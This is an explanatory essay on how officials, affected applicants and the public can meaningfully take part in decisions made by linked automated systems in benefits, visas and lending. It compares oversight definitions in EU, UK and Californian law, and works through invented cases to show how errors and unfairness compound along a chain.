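# Meaningful human participation in decisions made by chains of algorithms

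## What is a chain of algorithms, and where do people take part in it?

A chain of algorithms is a series of two or more automated systems in which the output of one is an input to the next, or decides which cases the next handles. Public bodies use such chains to award benefits, process visas and choose whom to investigate for fraud, and banks use them to grant loans. In social care, for example, one program may score a person's needs, another may turn the score into a level of funding, and a third may set the person's place in the queue. The steps before a given step are upstream of it, and the steps after it are downstream. People can take part at several points. Officials check results, applicants supply facts and object to mistakes, and the public has a say, through parliaments and consultations, in the rules that programmers write into the software.

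### Rules, scores and thresholds

In administration, the word "algorithm" covers much more than artificial intelligence. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Why are we auditing algorithms?* (2020) uses it for any set of rules that a computer follows automatically to calculate the answer to a question or problem. The Court's *An audit of 9 algorithms used by the Dutch government* (2022) describes one algorithm that links a number plate to an address so that a traffic fine arrives at the right house, and another that checks whether a tenant qualifies for rent allowance. Dutch ministry guidelines, quoted in *The Legal Systems Selected for Comparison*, add that an algorithm may "take a decision, or inform a decision". Many algorithms in a chain only inform a decision, for example by passing a number to another program, but that number can still determine the outcome.

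Programmers can write an algorithm's rules, or a computer can derive them from past cases. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind of system "hand-coded" and gives as examples the platforms that check eligibility for public benefits in Florida, Texas and California. The second kind is a learned model. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses one to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. The model uses logistic regression, which multiplies each recorded fact about a family by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The weights come from the county's historical child welfare records.

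Auditors can read those weights, but even experts cannot understand the learned logic of a deep neural network, so auditors have to probe it from outside with test cases. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside reviewers suggested Canada's immigration department experiment with more complex methods for sorting visa applications. The department stayed with a decision tree, in effect a branching list of questions, because staff could explain it.

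But fixed rules don't guarantee clarity or fairness. Thousands of them can interact in ways that no caseworker can follow, and Rystrøm and colleagues describe how a seemingly neutral rule that refuses benefits after six months of continuous unemployment could exclude women on maternity leave. The American benefits platforms typically failed because someone had coded rules wrongly. Such an error is at least in a particular line of code, whereas a bad learned rule may stem from the data, the model, its designer or its user, which makes responsibility harder to assign.

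Many algorithms, of either type, produce a risk score, a number that estimates how likely an outcome is, or how great a need is, for one person or case. To turn scores into decisions, an agency sets a threshold, the cut-off between one category and another. Police in Durham, England, used a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Categories are easy to act on, but they discard information. With a cut-off at 60, people who score 41 and 59 may end up in the same category, while people who score 59 and 60 end up in different ones.

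Changing the scoring can also change who qualifies, even when nobody's health has changed. Missouri began using a new scoring algorithm for home care in October 2024, and a state spokesperson said nearly 8,000 older people and people with disabilities could lose their care within a year, according to KBIA's *Missourians with disabilities and seniors could lose at-home care* (2024).

### Four ways to link systems

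The simplest way to link algorithms is in series, with one system's output going straight into the next. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), describes how a German bank considering a loan feeds a credit bureau's score into its own model of default risk.

Triage means using a score to decide which cases a human will look at. The same bank's model works like a traffic light. Green means approval, red means rejection, and only yellow cases go to a risk analyst, so an applicant can be rejected without an analyst examining the case. Das and colleagues report that the software in Canada's visa system sorts applications into tiers and can automatically find an applicant eligible, but only an officer can refuse one. Both organisations combine automation with human judgment, but where they place the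 human makes a great difference to an applicant with a weak file.

Systems that read the same record in a shared database are linked, even if they never exchange a score. In the Netherlands, a single change in the national personal records reaches every affiliated agency within 24 hours and can alter a family's allowances and then its income tax, according to Radboud Recharge, a Radboud University publication that interviewed the lawyer Marlies van Eck about her research on such chains.

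In a loop, the next version of the score is trained on past outcomes. The Justice Gap, a British magazine on law and justice, argues that policing algorithms keep directing attention to the communities that police already watch most closely. This can happen even if two districts have the same rate of offending. If officers spend twice as many hours in one of them, they will probably record more offences there, a model trained on those records will give that district the higher score, and the higher score will lead to more patrols there. The strength of the effect in a given city depends on how closely patrols follow the score and on whether the records include crimes that residents report. Retraining can create a loop outside policing too. The reviewers of Canada's visa system endorsed a three-month retraining cycle, and if the new training data include decisions on applications that the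 old model sorted, the old sorting can influence the new model.

Real chains combine these links, as the bank does with its series and its triage. A chain can also be contained in what looks like a single product. The EDPS points out that the recommendation on an official's screen may be the last in a sequence of automated steps, each of which has already partly determined which data count and what they imply.

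### The reviewer, the affected person and the public

The reviewer is the official or employee who is meant to check an algorithm's result before or after it takes effect. A reviewer overrides the result by replacing it with a different one. Reviewers who can override a result do not always do so, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence against it. In the extreme case, a decision made without meaningful human involvement is called "solely automated" in data protection law.

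In practice, several people take part at different stages, rather than one person watching one machine. HIIG found this in lending. Front-desk staff take the loan application and help the customer avoid input errors, but have no authority over clear-cut results. Risk analysts do have authority, though mainly over the yellow cases. One customer adviser recalled assuming that some parents on parental leave could not get a mortgage. The exception depended on a conversation in which a caseworker told him to process their application by hand.

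The affected person is the person the decision is about. They can take part by supplying facts, correcting them, and contesting the result, which means challenging it before someone with the power to change it. To do any of this, they need some idea of what counted in the decision. Das and colleagues read online discussions among applicants for Canadian visas and found people working out the criteria from one another's refusals. One asked whether C$1,500 had really been too little for a friend who only had a layover of about four hours.

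Finally, members of the public can help set the rules through elections, consultations, campaigning and advisory bodies, whether or not they ever apply for anything themselves. The EDPS wants workers' representatives and affected communities to have "a seat at the table" when organisations design systems for hiring or managing staff. In government, this kind of participation becomes more important as automation spreads. Rystrøm and colleagues describe a shift from "street-level" to "system-level" bureaucracy, in which discretion moves from caseworkers to software. Where this happens, people who want to influence decisions have to influence the software's design or those who commission it. Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021), in *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, list public participation among the things that government algorithms affect, alongside privacy and accountability.

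### One applicant, four steps

Irene is an invented applicant who is 82, lives alone and wants help at home. The outline of her chain comes from Australia's home care programme. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* says that a professional in that programme gathers the information, and two algorithms then determine the funding and the priority. The numbers used here are imaginary.

An assessor visits Irene and enters her answers in a form. A scoring program adds up points for each need, to a maximum of 100. A funding program assigns the total to one of five levels, with thresholds at 20, 40, 60 and 80. A priority program then puts people who live alone and are at level 4 or 5 in the urgent queue, and everyone else in the standard queue.

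Irene needs help dressing on most mornings, but on the day of the assessor's visit she has dressed herself and says that she manages. The assessor ticks "independent", which adds no points, instead of "needs daily help", which adds six. Irene therefore scores 57 instead of 63, which puts her in level 3 and the standard queue instead of level 4 and the urgent queue. If her other needs had brought her score to 70, the same error would not have changed her level, because 70 and the correct score of 76 are both in level 4. The harm depends on whether the error moves her score across a threshold, which Irene and the assessor may not know.

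Each group could step in at each point:

| Step | A reviewer | Irene | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | The assessor can ask what happens on a bad morning. | She can describe her worst days, or have her daughter present. | Patient groups can press for questions about bad days. |
| Score | An official can compare the 57 points with the assessor's notes. | She can ask which answers earned points, and correct the one on dressing. | An advisory panel can debate how many points each need should earn. |
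| Funding level | An official can override level 3, if the law permits it. | She can contest the level before an appeal body. | Legislators can fix the thresholds in published rules. |
| Waiting-list priority | A case manager can move her up after a fall. | She can report the fall and ask for a new ranking. | Citizens can argue about how much living alone should count. |

### Why organisations link systems

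An organisation could keep all of these openings by putting a person between each pair of programs. Few do, and they have good reasons, the most obvious being speed. Thousands of people apply for Dutch allowances every day, and the Netherlands Court of Audit says algorithms are used because such applications need to be handled faster and more smoothly. When programs pass results to each other directly, nobody has to retype them, and files don't wait for someone to handle them between steps.

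Linking can also spare citizens paperwork. Van Eck told Radboud Recharge that people in many countries still carry documents from one agency to the next, while the Dutch network does this for them. She said it also makes mistakes harder to undo.

Equal treatment is a more contested reason. A fixed formula gives two people with the same answers the same score, whoever handles the file. Van Eck has South American students who like that the Dutch state knows them by a number rather than their surname, because they expect this to give them fairer chances. *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* (Hindustan Times) reports that Australia also limits human changes to the outcome in order to give thousands of older people consistent results. But consistency within one system does not extend to others. *Automation and the Fight for Healthcare* (Osman, Paul and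 Weil, 2025) examines the algorithms that five American states use to decide who qualifies for home care under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. It found that the same person, measured against the same federal requirement, got significantly different results from state to state.

A score also gives an agency a way to direct a limited care budget. According to the article on KBIA's site, a spokesperson for Missouri's health department defended its new algorithm by saying the department wanted to secure care for those with the most severe needs. Osman and colleagues, who write as advocates for a right to care, see such algorithms as a "dial" that lets states cut spending without the public comment process required to change written regulations. They cite minutes of meetings in Nebraska where consultants offered to adjust the algorithm, if the state wished, so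 that fewer current recipients would qualify. Both accounts can be true, because a threshold in software can direct help to those who need it most and also let an agency change who gets help without consulting the public.

None of these reasons requires people to lose their part in the decision, but linking the steps changes what affected people, reviewers and the public can achieve by taking part. If Irene's daughter calls to correct the answer about dressing, Irene's budget and place in the queue improve only if the later programs run again. A case manager who sees "level 3, lives alone" cannot tell from this that one tick on a form produced the level. Citizens may have debated the points for each need without being told that the funding level also affects people's place in the queue. HIIG found that in lending, neither individuals nor institutions had a complete overview of the automated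 process.

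## What makes human participation meaningful?

Participation is meaningful when people can change the outcome and know enough to judge whether they should. Organisations often wrongly think they meet this standard. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, engaged with more than 30 employers about AI in recruitment, according to the law firm Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*. Most employers thought their software only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and picked the candidates. The ICO concluded in *Meaningful human involvement* that employers were, in practice, making solely automated decisions.

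In the ICO's case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the hiring manager has been trained to review every score. The manager studies the green candidates, reads some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though a person made the final click. The German bank with the traffic-light model had built a similar division into its software, but here it came from the manager's habits, so nobody would find it by reading the employer's procedures.

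### Approval without a decision

In *Liable, but not in control?* (2019), Ben Wagner, who studies technology policy, used the term "quasi-automation" for a process that is fully automatic except that a human rubber-stamps the result. His three cases were self-driving cars, border searches that start from airline passenger records, and content moderation on social media. Wagner was mainly worried about liability. Once a human signs off, the rules for automated decisions stop applying, and the rules for human decisions apply as if the human had really decided. An affected person can therefore lose the protections that come with automation, and an employee can take the blame for a result they barely controlled.

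The European Data Protection Supervisor suggests that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is acting alone and set up effective oversight on that basis.

A high approval rate does not prove quasi-automation. If a program is right in 98 cases out of 100, a careful reviewer will approve about 98 of them, and a careless one will approve all 100. Telling the two apart requires looking at the conditions in which they work.

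### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs relevant information, competence, time, authority to change the result, and freedom from pressure to agree. *Humans in the loop* (Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, 2025) covers several of these, asking which options and data the human has, whether the time is sufficient, and who is liable. The NSW Ombudsman's advice for public agencies in New South Wales, *What to consider when introducing or reviewing automated decision-making (ADM) systems*, is more concrete, and its list includes access to the source information the system used and to anything else relevant.

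Competence includes knowing where the system tends to go wrong. The EDPS warns that people defer to software when it handles specialised data they feel unqualified to question. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a guide to overseeing algorithms in American public benefits, acknowledges that it is unclear what training to prevent this should look like, and tells agencies to monitor whether their approach works.

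Time is harder to secure, because agencies often buy these systems to save it. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban point out that a benefits system may process millions of claims, and that overseeing it takes staff and money. If an agency treats all review time as waste, its reviewers won't have time to read the files they are entitled to examine.

The NSW Ombudsman distinguishes between the authority to reject an output and the "practical ability" to do so. A caseworker may have permission to change a funding level while the software offers no way to enter a different one. Even when a change is possible, according to the EDPS, reviewers may hold back from overriding a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later turns out to be correct. They can blame the system for a bad decision only if they followed its recommendation. The Ombudsman adds that control can shift towards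 the software over time, so an agency that checked its reviewers' conditions at launch needs to check them again.

### Four official definitions

Regulators and legislators have written their own versions of this test. The table compares two definitions of human involvement from European data protection law, one from California's privacy rules, and the oversight requirements of the EU AI Act.

| Condition | EU guidelines (2018) | ICO's draft guidance (2026) | California's rules | EU AI Act, Article 14 |
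|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | All the relevant data | The data and factors behind the decision | The output and other relevant information | Enough to interpret the output correctly |
| Competence | Competence to change the decision | Training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | Knowledge of how to use and interpret the output | Understanding of the system's capacities and limits |
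| Time | No requirement | Review before the decision takes effect, but no minimum time | No requirement | No requirement |
| Authority | Authority to change the decision | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Authority to make or change the decision | Ability to disregard, override or reverse the output, or stop the system |
| Pressure to agree | No "token gesture" | Active involvement, not a "token gesture" | No requirement | Awareness of automation bias |

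All four contain some form of authority. None contains enough time, and none protects a reviewer from a manager who dislikes overrides.

The EU's data protection authorities wrote their guidelines to interpret the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The GDPR's article on automated decisions does not contain the word "meaningful". *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes the authorities' warning that an organisation cannot avoid the rules on automated decisions "by fabricating human involvement", and notes that nobody has yet fully defined what makes an intervention meaningful.

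The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 inserted Article 22A into the UK GDPR, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The new provisions have applied since 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Parliament did not define "meaningful". Under the revised chapter on the *Rights of the data subject*, anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and a minister can, with Parliament's approval, specify whether particular kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

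The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), provides the detail and is stricter than the statute's short phrase might suggest. The ICO wants reviewers to apply its criteria every time they make a decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system or merely entering the data does not count either. If Irene lived in Britain, the assessor who visited her would therefore not count as meaningful human involvement, despite being the only person in the process who had met her.

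This guidance may still change. The consultation on it closed on 29 May 2026, according to the ICO (2026), and Edwin Coe expected a final version later in the year, with a statutory code of practice to follow.

An early draft of California's rules, from the California Privacy Protection Agency, CPPA (2024), covered software that produces a score which a human reviewer then uses as a primary factor in a significant decision. The final rules are much narrower, applying only if a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. According to the CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply, and the rules do not bind government agencies.

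Article 14 of the AI Act, by contrast, requires companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand, monitor and override them while they are in use. Whether anyone does so depends on the organisation using the system. Article 26 requires that organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), reported that the EU had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

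How strictly a regulator reads these definitions matters a great deal to affected people, because in the UK and California human involvement can also exempt a decision from the rules on automated decisions. British organisations that make significant decisions automatically must provide four safeguards: information about the decision, a way to make representations, human intervention, and a way to contest the result. If a reviewer's involvement is meaningful, none of the four is compulsory under that provision. The ICO tells employers that they may choose between providing the safeguards and involving a human meaningfully. But a conscientious reviewer may read every file without ever speaking to the applicant, in which case the reviewer's participation has replaced the applicant's.

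### Notice, reasons and a hearing

The affected person's participation therefore needs a separate test. It requires notice that there is a decision, reasons for it, a hearing, and a decision-maker who can change the outcome. Each requirement depends on the one before, because people don't ask for reasons for a decision they don't know about, and they have little to discuss at a hearing if they haven't been given reasons.

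*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) collects examples of failure at several of these points. It cites reports by the AI Now Institute that American states using algorithms had failed to tell people about decisions, explain them adequately, or say how to appeal. It also cites Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users. Of the 230 who had appealed against a platform's moderation decisions, many had difficulty, often because the platform had given them no instructions, and some never received a reply.

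The reasons have to be specific enough to argue with. Irene can't find anything to dispute in "Level 3 reflects your assessed needs", but she can see the mistake in "Dressing: independent, no points". Lyons and colleagues distinguish this kind of challenge from what some computer scientists call recourse, in which a person learns what to change to get a different result next time. Recourse is useful to a loan applicant who could pay off a credit card, but it assumes that the original decision was correct, and the decision about Irene was wrong.

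California's appeals procedure is a better model for hearing the person affected than its definition of human involvement. Businesses don't have to let people opt out of automated decisions if they offer a human appeal instead. According to an unofficial copy of the rule, myctrl.tools' *7221(b)(1)(A)*, the appeal reviewer must consider the information the consumer provides and must have authority to change the decision. The definition of human involvement doesn't require anyone to consider information from the consumer.

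### The public and Arnstein's ladder

Even if Irene uses all these rights, the scoring system may still give too few points for living alone. Changing that is up to the public. Public participation is meaningful if people can influence the rules while the rule-makers are still willing and able to change them.

The best-known scale for judging participation comes from "A Ladder of Citizen Participation", which Sherry Arnstein published in 1969 after advising the US government on citizen participation in its urban programmes. The ladder has eight rungs. She called the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, non-participation, because officials use them to persuade citizens rather than listen to them. She called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, degrees of tokenism, because people may learn about a plan, comment on it or even join a committee, but officials can ignore them.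 On the top three rungs, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, citizens share or hold the power to decide.

In Irene's case, a leaflet about the scoring system would be informing, and a survey would be consultation. A patients' panel that could only advise on the points would be placation. If the agency needed the panel's agreement to change the points, that would be partnership. Expert bodies can be on the lower rungs too. In 2020 the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS reports that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

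When people participate matters as much as how much power they have. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want current benefit recipients to have a say in whether an agency adopts a system and in its design, use and oversight. They warn that agencies may overlook early design and the period well after launch. A consultation held between those stages, when the contract is signed and the software is nearly finished, may leave participants little to decide beyond details such as the wording of letters.

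Arnstein admitted that her ladder was a simplification, since neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc. California's rulemaking supports her point. The CPPA opened its proposal to comment in November 2024, extended the deadline because of the Los Angeles wildfires, held two public hearings and changed the text before adopting it in July 2025. Participation clearly had an effect. The agency says it narrowed the definition of automated decision-making in response to comments asking it to, and Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* adds that the state's governor had urged caution to avoid stifling the AI industry. The narrower definition removed rights that the earlier draft would have given people whose reviewers lean on a score. Judging participation therefore requires asking whether the people subject to the decisions had influence,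 not only whether the public did.

### Two reviewers, one file

Paul and Leila are invented reviewers in two offices that use the same home-care software. Each receives Irene's file, which still contains the mistaken answer about dressing, before her funding level takes effect.

Paul has completed the training and understands how the points work. His screen shows Irene's total, her level and that she lives alone. He has 100 files to clear in a seven-and-a-half-hour working day, or four and a half minutes for each. He can change a level, but he must justify every change to his manager, while approvals need no justification. The manager also circulates a monthly list of the staff with the most overrides. Paul sees that 57 points belong in level 3 and approves the level.

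Paul has the competence and, on paper, the authority, but he lacks information and time, and he is under pressure to agree. He would fail the ICO's draft criteria because he does not take into account the data behind the score. He would also fail California's definition, if it applied to his office, because he looks only at the output. If his employer added the assessor's notes to his screen without giving him more time to read them, he would look much more like a meaningful reviewer on paper, although little about his work would have changed. The software might well satisfy Article 14 either way, since it has an override function that he understands.

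Leila's screen shows the answers and notes as well as the score. She reads in the notes that Irene's daughter "comes by most mornings to do buttons", which doesn't fit the answer "independent". She phones Irene, explains what the form says and asks what a bad morning is like. Then she corrects the answer and reruns the later programs, which moves Irene up to level 4 and into the urgent queue. Leila records why she made the change and sends Irene a letter listing the answers that earned points and explaining how to object. Her manager checks a sample of her approvals and overrides.

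Leila passes, and would have passed even if the phone call had confirmed the original answer and she had approved level 3. Irene received notice, reasons and a hearing from someone who could change the result. But neither can change the number of points for dressing or move the threshold from 60, so if the scale is unfair, Leila can only apply it more carefully.

### What if the reviewer makes decisions worse?

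Leila was right about Irene, but good working conditions do not guarantee good judgment. Suppose that 1,000 people apply to her office for a higher level of care. The program decides 900 cases correctly, wrongly refuses 80 people and wrongly accepts 20. The reviewers phone every applicant. They correct 50 of the wrongful refusals, but out of sympathy they also accept 70 applicants who do not qualify. This leaves 30 wrongful refusals and 90 wrongful acceptances, so correct decisions fall from 900 to 880. Was the reviewers' participation meaningful?

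The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that "improves the quality of the decisions". If accuracy is the measure of quality, human involvement that does not make decisions more accurate is not meaningful under this definition. The definition has the advantage that an organisation cannot satisfy it with procedures alone. The US Supreme Court took a related approach in Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), a case about disability benefits. To decide how much of a hearing people should have, the Court weighed what they stood to lose, the risk of error and the likely value of further safeguards, and the government's interests, including cost. This reasoning offers little support for hearings that do not reduce errors.

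But accuracy is only one way to measure outcomes. If wrongly refusing someone care is twice as bad as wrongly granting it, the program alone causes 180 units of harm (80 × 2 + 20) and the program with the reviewers causes 150 (30 × 2 + 90), so the less accurate process is better. Whether a refusal is twice as bad is a political question that no accuracy test can settle, and the public ought to have a say in it. In many benefits cases, there is no agreed right answer to count errors against, because the proper amount of care is partly a matter of judgment.

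Others value participation for its own sake. Lyons and colleagues describe the ability to contest important decisions as a way to uphold human dignity and autonomy. On this view, Irene deserves an explanation and a reply because the decision is about her life, and a state that gives her neither has treated her badly even if her funding level is correct. Another argument is that participation makes decisions more legitimate, because people have more reason to accept a decision that goes against them if they could put their case to someone who was free to agree with it. That might justify a small loss of accuracy.

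Respect for applicants does not justify keeping every reviewer, though. Paul never speaks to anyone, so if he made decisions less accurate, neither side would defend him. If he made them more accurate, supporters of the outcomes view would approve of him, while the other side would still object that Irene had no hearing. Only a reviewer such as Leila, who listens to people but gets more cases wrong, really divides the two sides. Even someone who cares most about respect should hesitate over her, because Irene wants the right care as well as a courteous phone call. So do the people behind Irene in the queue, who wait longer each time Leila moves an ineligible applicant ahead of them.

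How often this conflict arises depends on what reviewers do. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban say that human oversight improves outcomes and limits bias, but that it is no panacea and there is little research on what it should look like in practice. The EDPS is more doubtful, and says that merely including a human is unlikely to prevent harmful results. Both sides could accept an arrangement in which every applicant has the right to correct the facts and receive an answer. Reviewers' freedom to depart from the score on agreed facts would depend on evidence that they use it well. Leila could then still change Irene's answer about dressing, but she could not move someone up a level merely because she felt sorry for them.

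## Can a reviewer at the end of a chain catch an error made at the start?

Leila caught the mistake about dressing because her screen showed the assessor's notes. A reviewer at the end of a chain may see only a funding level and a proposed place in the queue, which can be consistent with each other even if an answer on the form was wrong. Research suggests that human reviewers can catch some earlier errors, but mainly when they can look at the facts of the case themselves.

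### How a category hides doubt

Tomas, another invented applicant, has a true need of 62 points on the scale used for Irene, so he belongs in level 4, which starts at 60. But a different assessor, or the same one on another day, would arrive at a slightly different total. If the possible totals follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 62 with a standard deviation of 5, about two-thirds of assessments would give him between 57 and 67 points. The threshold is 0.4 standard deviations below his true need, and about 34% of a normal distribution lies below that point. So Tomas would have roughly a one-in-three chance of ending up in level 3, even if nobody ticked a wrong box and the software worked as designed.

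Suppose he scores 58, and another applicant, Ana, scores 45. The funding program puts them both in level 3 and passes only the level to the priority program. If all true needs in this part of the scale are equally common, the chance that an applicant's true need is 60 or more is about 34% for a score of 58 and about 0.1% for a score of 45. The agency could have calculated this, but neither the priority program nor a reviewer who sees only its output receives the scores. If the reviewer has time to look into only one of the two files, she has no basis for choosing which. One proposed remedy is to pass the score and its margin of error along with the level.

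Scores are also uncertain because two models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about individuals, which computer scientists call predictive multiplicity. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, built two models to predict who would be admitted to a selective American university, using the same method and the same kinds of information but slightly different historical data. The models performed similarly overall but gave more than 70% of applicants different scores on a ten-point scale. An admissions officer who sees only "7 out of 10" cannot tell that an equally good model might have produced a 5.

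### How errors add up

Now suppose, again for illustration, that a chain has three steps and each gets 10% of cases wrong. Suppose also that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another, and that errors never cancel out. The chance that a case gets through all three steps without an error is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, so 27.1% of cases contain at least one error. A manager who tests the steps separately and finds each 90% accurate may not realise that more than a quarter of cases contain an error.

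A reviewer who catches half of the last step's errors but cannot examine earlier steps lowers the last step's error rate from 10% to 5%. The share of cases with an error falls to 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95), or about 23.1%. If she could examine all three steps and still caught only half of the errors at each, the share would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3%. The further improvement comes from her access to the earlier steps, though she would need more time to review them.

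In real chains, errors are often related. If several programs draw on the same muddled records, they may make errors about the same family at every step. The table shows how many cases would still contain an error under three assumptions about how much the errors overlap, if catching an error corrects only the step where it happened.

| Where the errors fall | No reviewer | Reviewer catches half of the last step's errors | Reviewer catches half of the errors at every step |
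|---|---|---|---|
| Independently of each other | 27.1% | 23.1% | 14.3% |
| All in the same 10% of cases | 10% | 10% | 8.8% |
| Never two in the same case | 30% | 25% | 15% |

When errors occur in the same files, they affect fewer people, but each file is harder to correct. A reviewer who checks only the last step fully corrects none of these files, because two earlier errors remain in each. A reviewer with access to all three steps could do much better by treating one mistake as a clue to others. If she rechecked the whole file whenever she found an error, and the recheck caught everything, she would miss only the files in which she had overlooked all three errors. That happens one time in eight, which would leave errors in 1.25% of cases.

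Errors can also cancel. Suppose each step passes on a yes-or-no result, and an error reverses it. Two errors in the same case then restore the right outcome, so 24.4% of outcomes are wrong instead of 27.1%. If the last step's error cancelled an earlier one, a reviewer who corrects only the last error turns a right outcome into a wrong one. Thresholds can also hide errors, as would have happened if Irene's other needs had brought her score to 70.

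### Fair steps, unfair chain

A reviewer can find an error in Irene's file by reading it. Unfairness between people is harder to find because it appears only when their cases are compared. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved in *Fairness Under Composition* that a chain can produce such unfairness even when every step is fair. They mainly used a definition called individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purpose of a task have similar chances of a good outcome. Someone has to specify a distance from 0 to 1 between any two people, and their chances must not differ by more than that distance.

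Dwork and Ilvento's main example is online advertising, where an employer and a grocery delivery service compete for a single advertising slot. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two people are equally qualified for the job and the employer bids for each of them 50% of the time. The grocery service bids for the first person 80% of the time and for the second 20% of the time, which is fair if the first buys far more groceries. If the grocery service wins whenever both bid, the first person sees the job advert 10% of the time (0.2 × 0.5) and the second sees it 40% of the time (0.8 × 0.5). Neither advertiser could discover this by checking its own bids. Changing the tie-breaking rule does not solve the problem in general, because they show that for any such rule there are fair advertisers whose combination is unfair.

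Their example of college admission and financial aid is a closer parallel to a benefits chain. A student can attend only if the college admits them and they get enough money. The admissions office compares students by ability, and the aid office compares them by need. Suppose two equally able students each have a 60% chance of admission. One has a 90% chance of sufficient aid. The other, whose parents earn more but still cannot pay the fees, has a 50% chance. Their chances of attending are 54% and 30%. The fairness of this gap depends on whether ability, need or some mixture of the two is the right standard for the combined result, and neither office has the job of deciding that.

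Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components separately cannot establish that a system is fair or unfair, since components that look unfair can sometimes form a fair whole. For the advertising case, they propose that the platform first pick an advertiser at random and then let only that one decide whether to bid. If the platform picks by coin toss, both people in the example would see the job advert 25% of the time, but the platform would show fewer adverts overall.

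The harm may fall on a group that the affected step has no record of. In another of their examples, home-goods companies outbid an employer for the attention of new mothers, so the employer reaches too few women. It responds by bidding more for all women. This evens out the numbers for men and women, but the extra adverts go to women without children and the mothers still miss out. The employer may have no data on who is a parent, and may not be allowed to collect any. A reviewer in a benefits office would have a similar problem if an upstream program had already diverted one group of applicants, because she can only review the files that reach her.

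### Trusting too much and trusting too little

A reviewer with access to an error may still not notice it. Automation bias leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites research in which complex tasks and time pressure made people rely on software too much, and research in which having to account for their decisions made them rely on it less.

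People can also make the opposite mistake. After seeing a program make errors, they stop following it even when it is still more accurate than they are, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic work, where there is a fact to discover, such as monitoring a cockpit or identifying a disease, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do. Many decisions about benefits involve both diagnosis and forecasting, since someone has to establish what Irene can do today and estimate what will happen to her without help.

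*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, offers a simple way to think about what a human adds. A program predicts from recorded facts, X, such as a defendant's age and criminal history, so its prediction is f(X). A judge can use X and also unrecorded information, U, such as an expression of remorse, but is subject to noise, ε, which includes tiredness and irrelevant impressions of how the defendant behaves. The judge's prediction is therefore g(X, U, ε).

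A human can therefore beat a program by using X better or by knowing things the program does not (U), provided noise does not cancel the gain. A chain can take away both advantages. By the last step, X may have shrunk to "level 3, lives alone", and a reviewer who never speaks to the applicant has hardly any U. Her judgment still varies from day to day, so if she overrides the result, she may add mostly noise.

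### Reviewers with no extra information

Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, studied people who had almost no information beyond what the program used. They recruited 2,140 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small tasks. 1,040 considered whether to detain defendants before trial, and 1,100 considered applications for government home improvement loans. In each setting, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see a risk score or not, and either to estimate risks or to make the decisions. Everyone read short profiles containing seven facts. The program used the same facts, except that the defendants' profiles also gave their race and gender.

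The scores improved people's predictions, raising the quality of their estimates from 0.72 to 0.75 for defendants and from 0.75 to 0.83 for loans, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their decisions did not improve to match. Participants who saw the scores estimated loan applicants' average risk of default at 24.3%, compared with 38.5% among those who did not, yet they rejected about as many applicants. Seeing a risk score made people more cautious. For an applicant with an estimated risk of 30%, the likelihood of rejection was 18.8% with the score and 8.7% without it.

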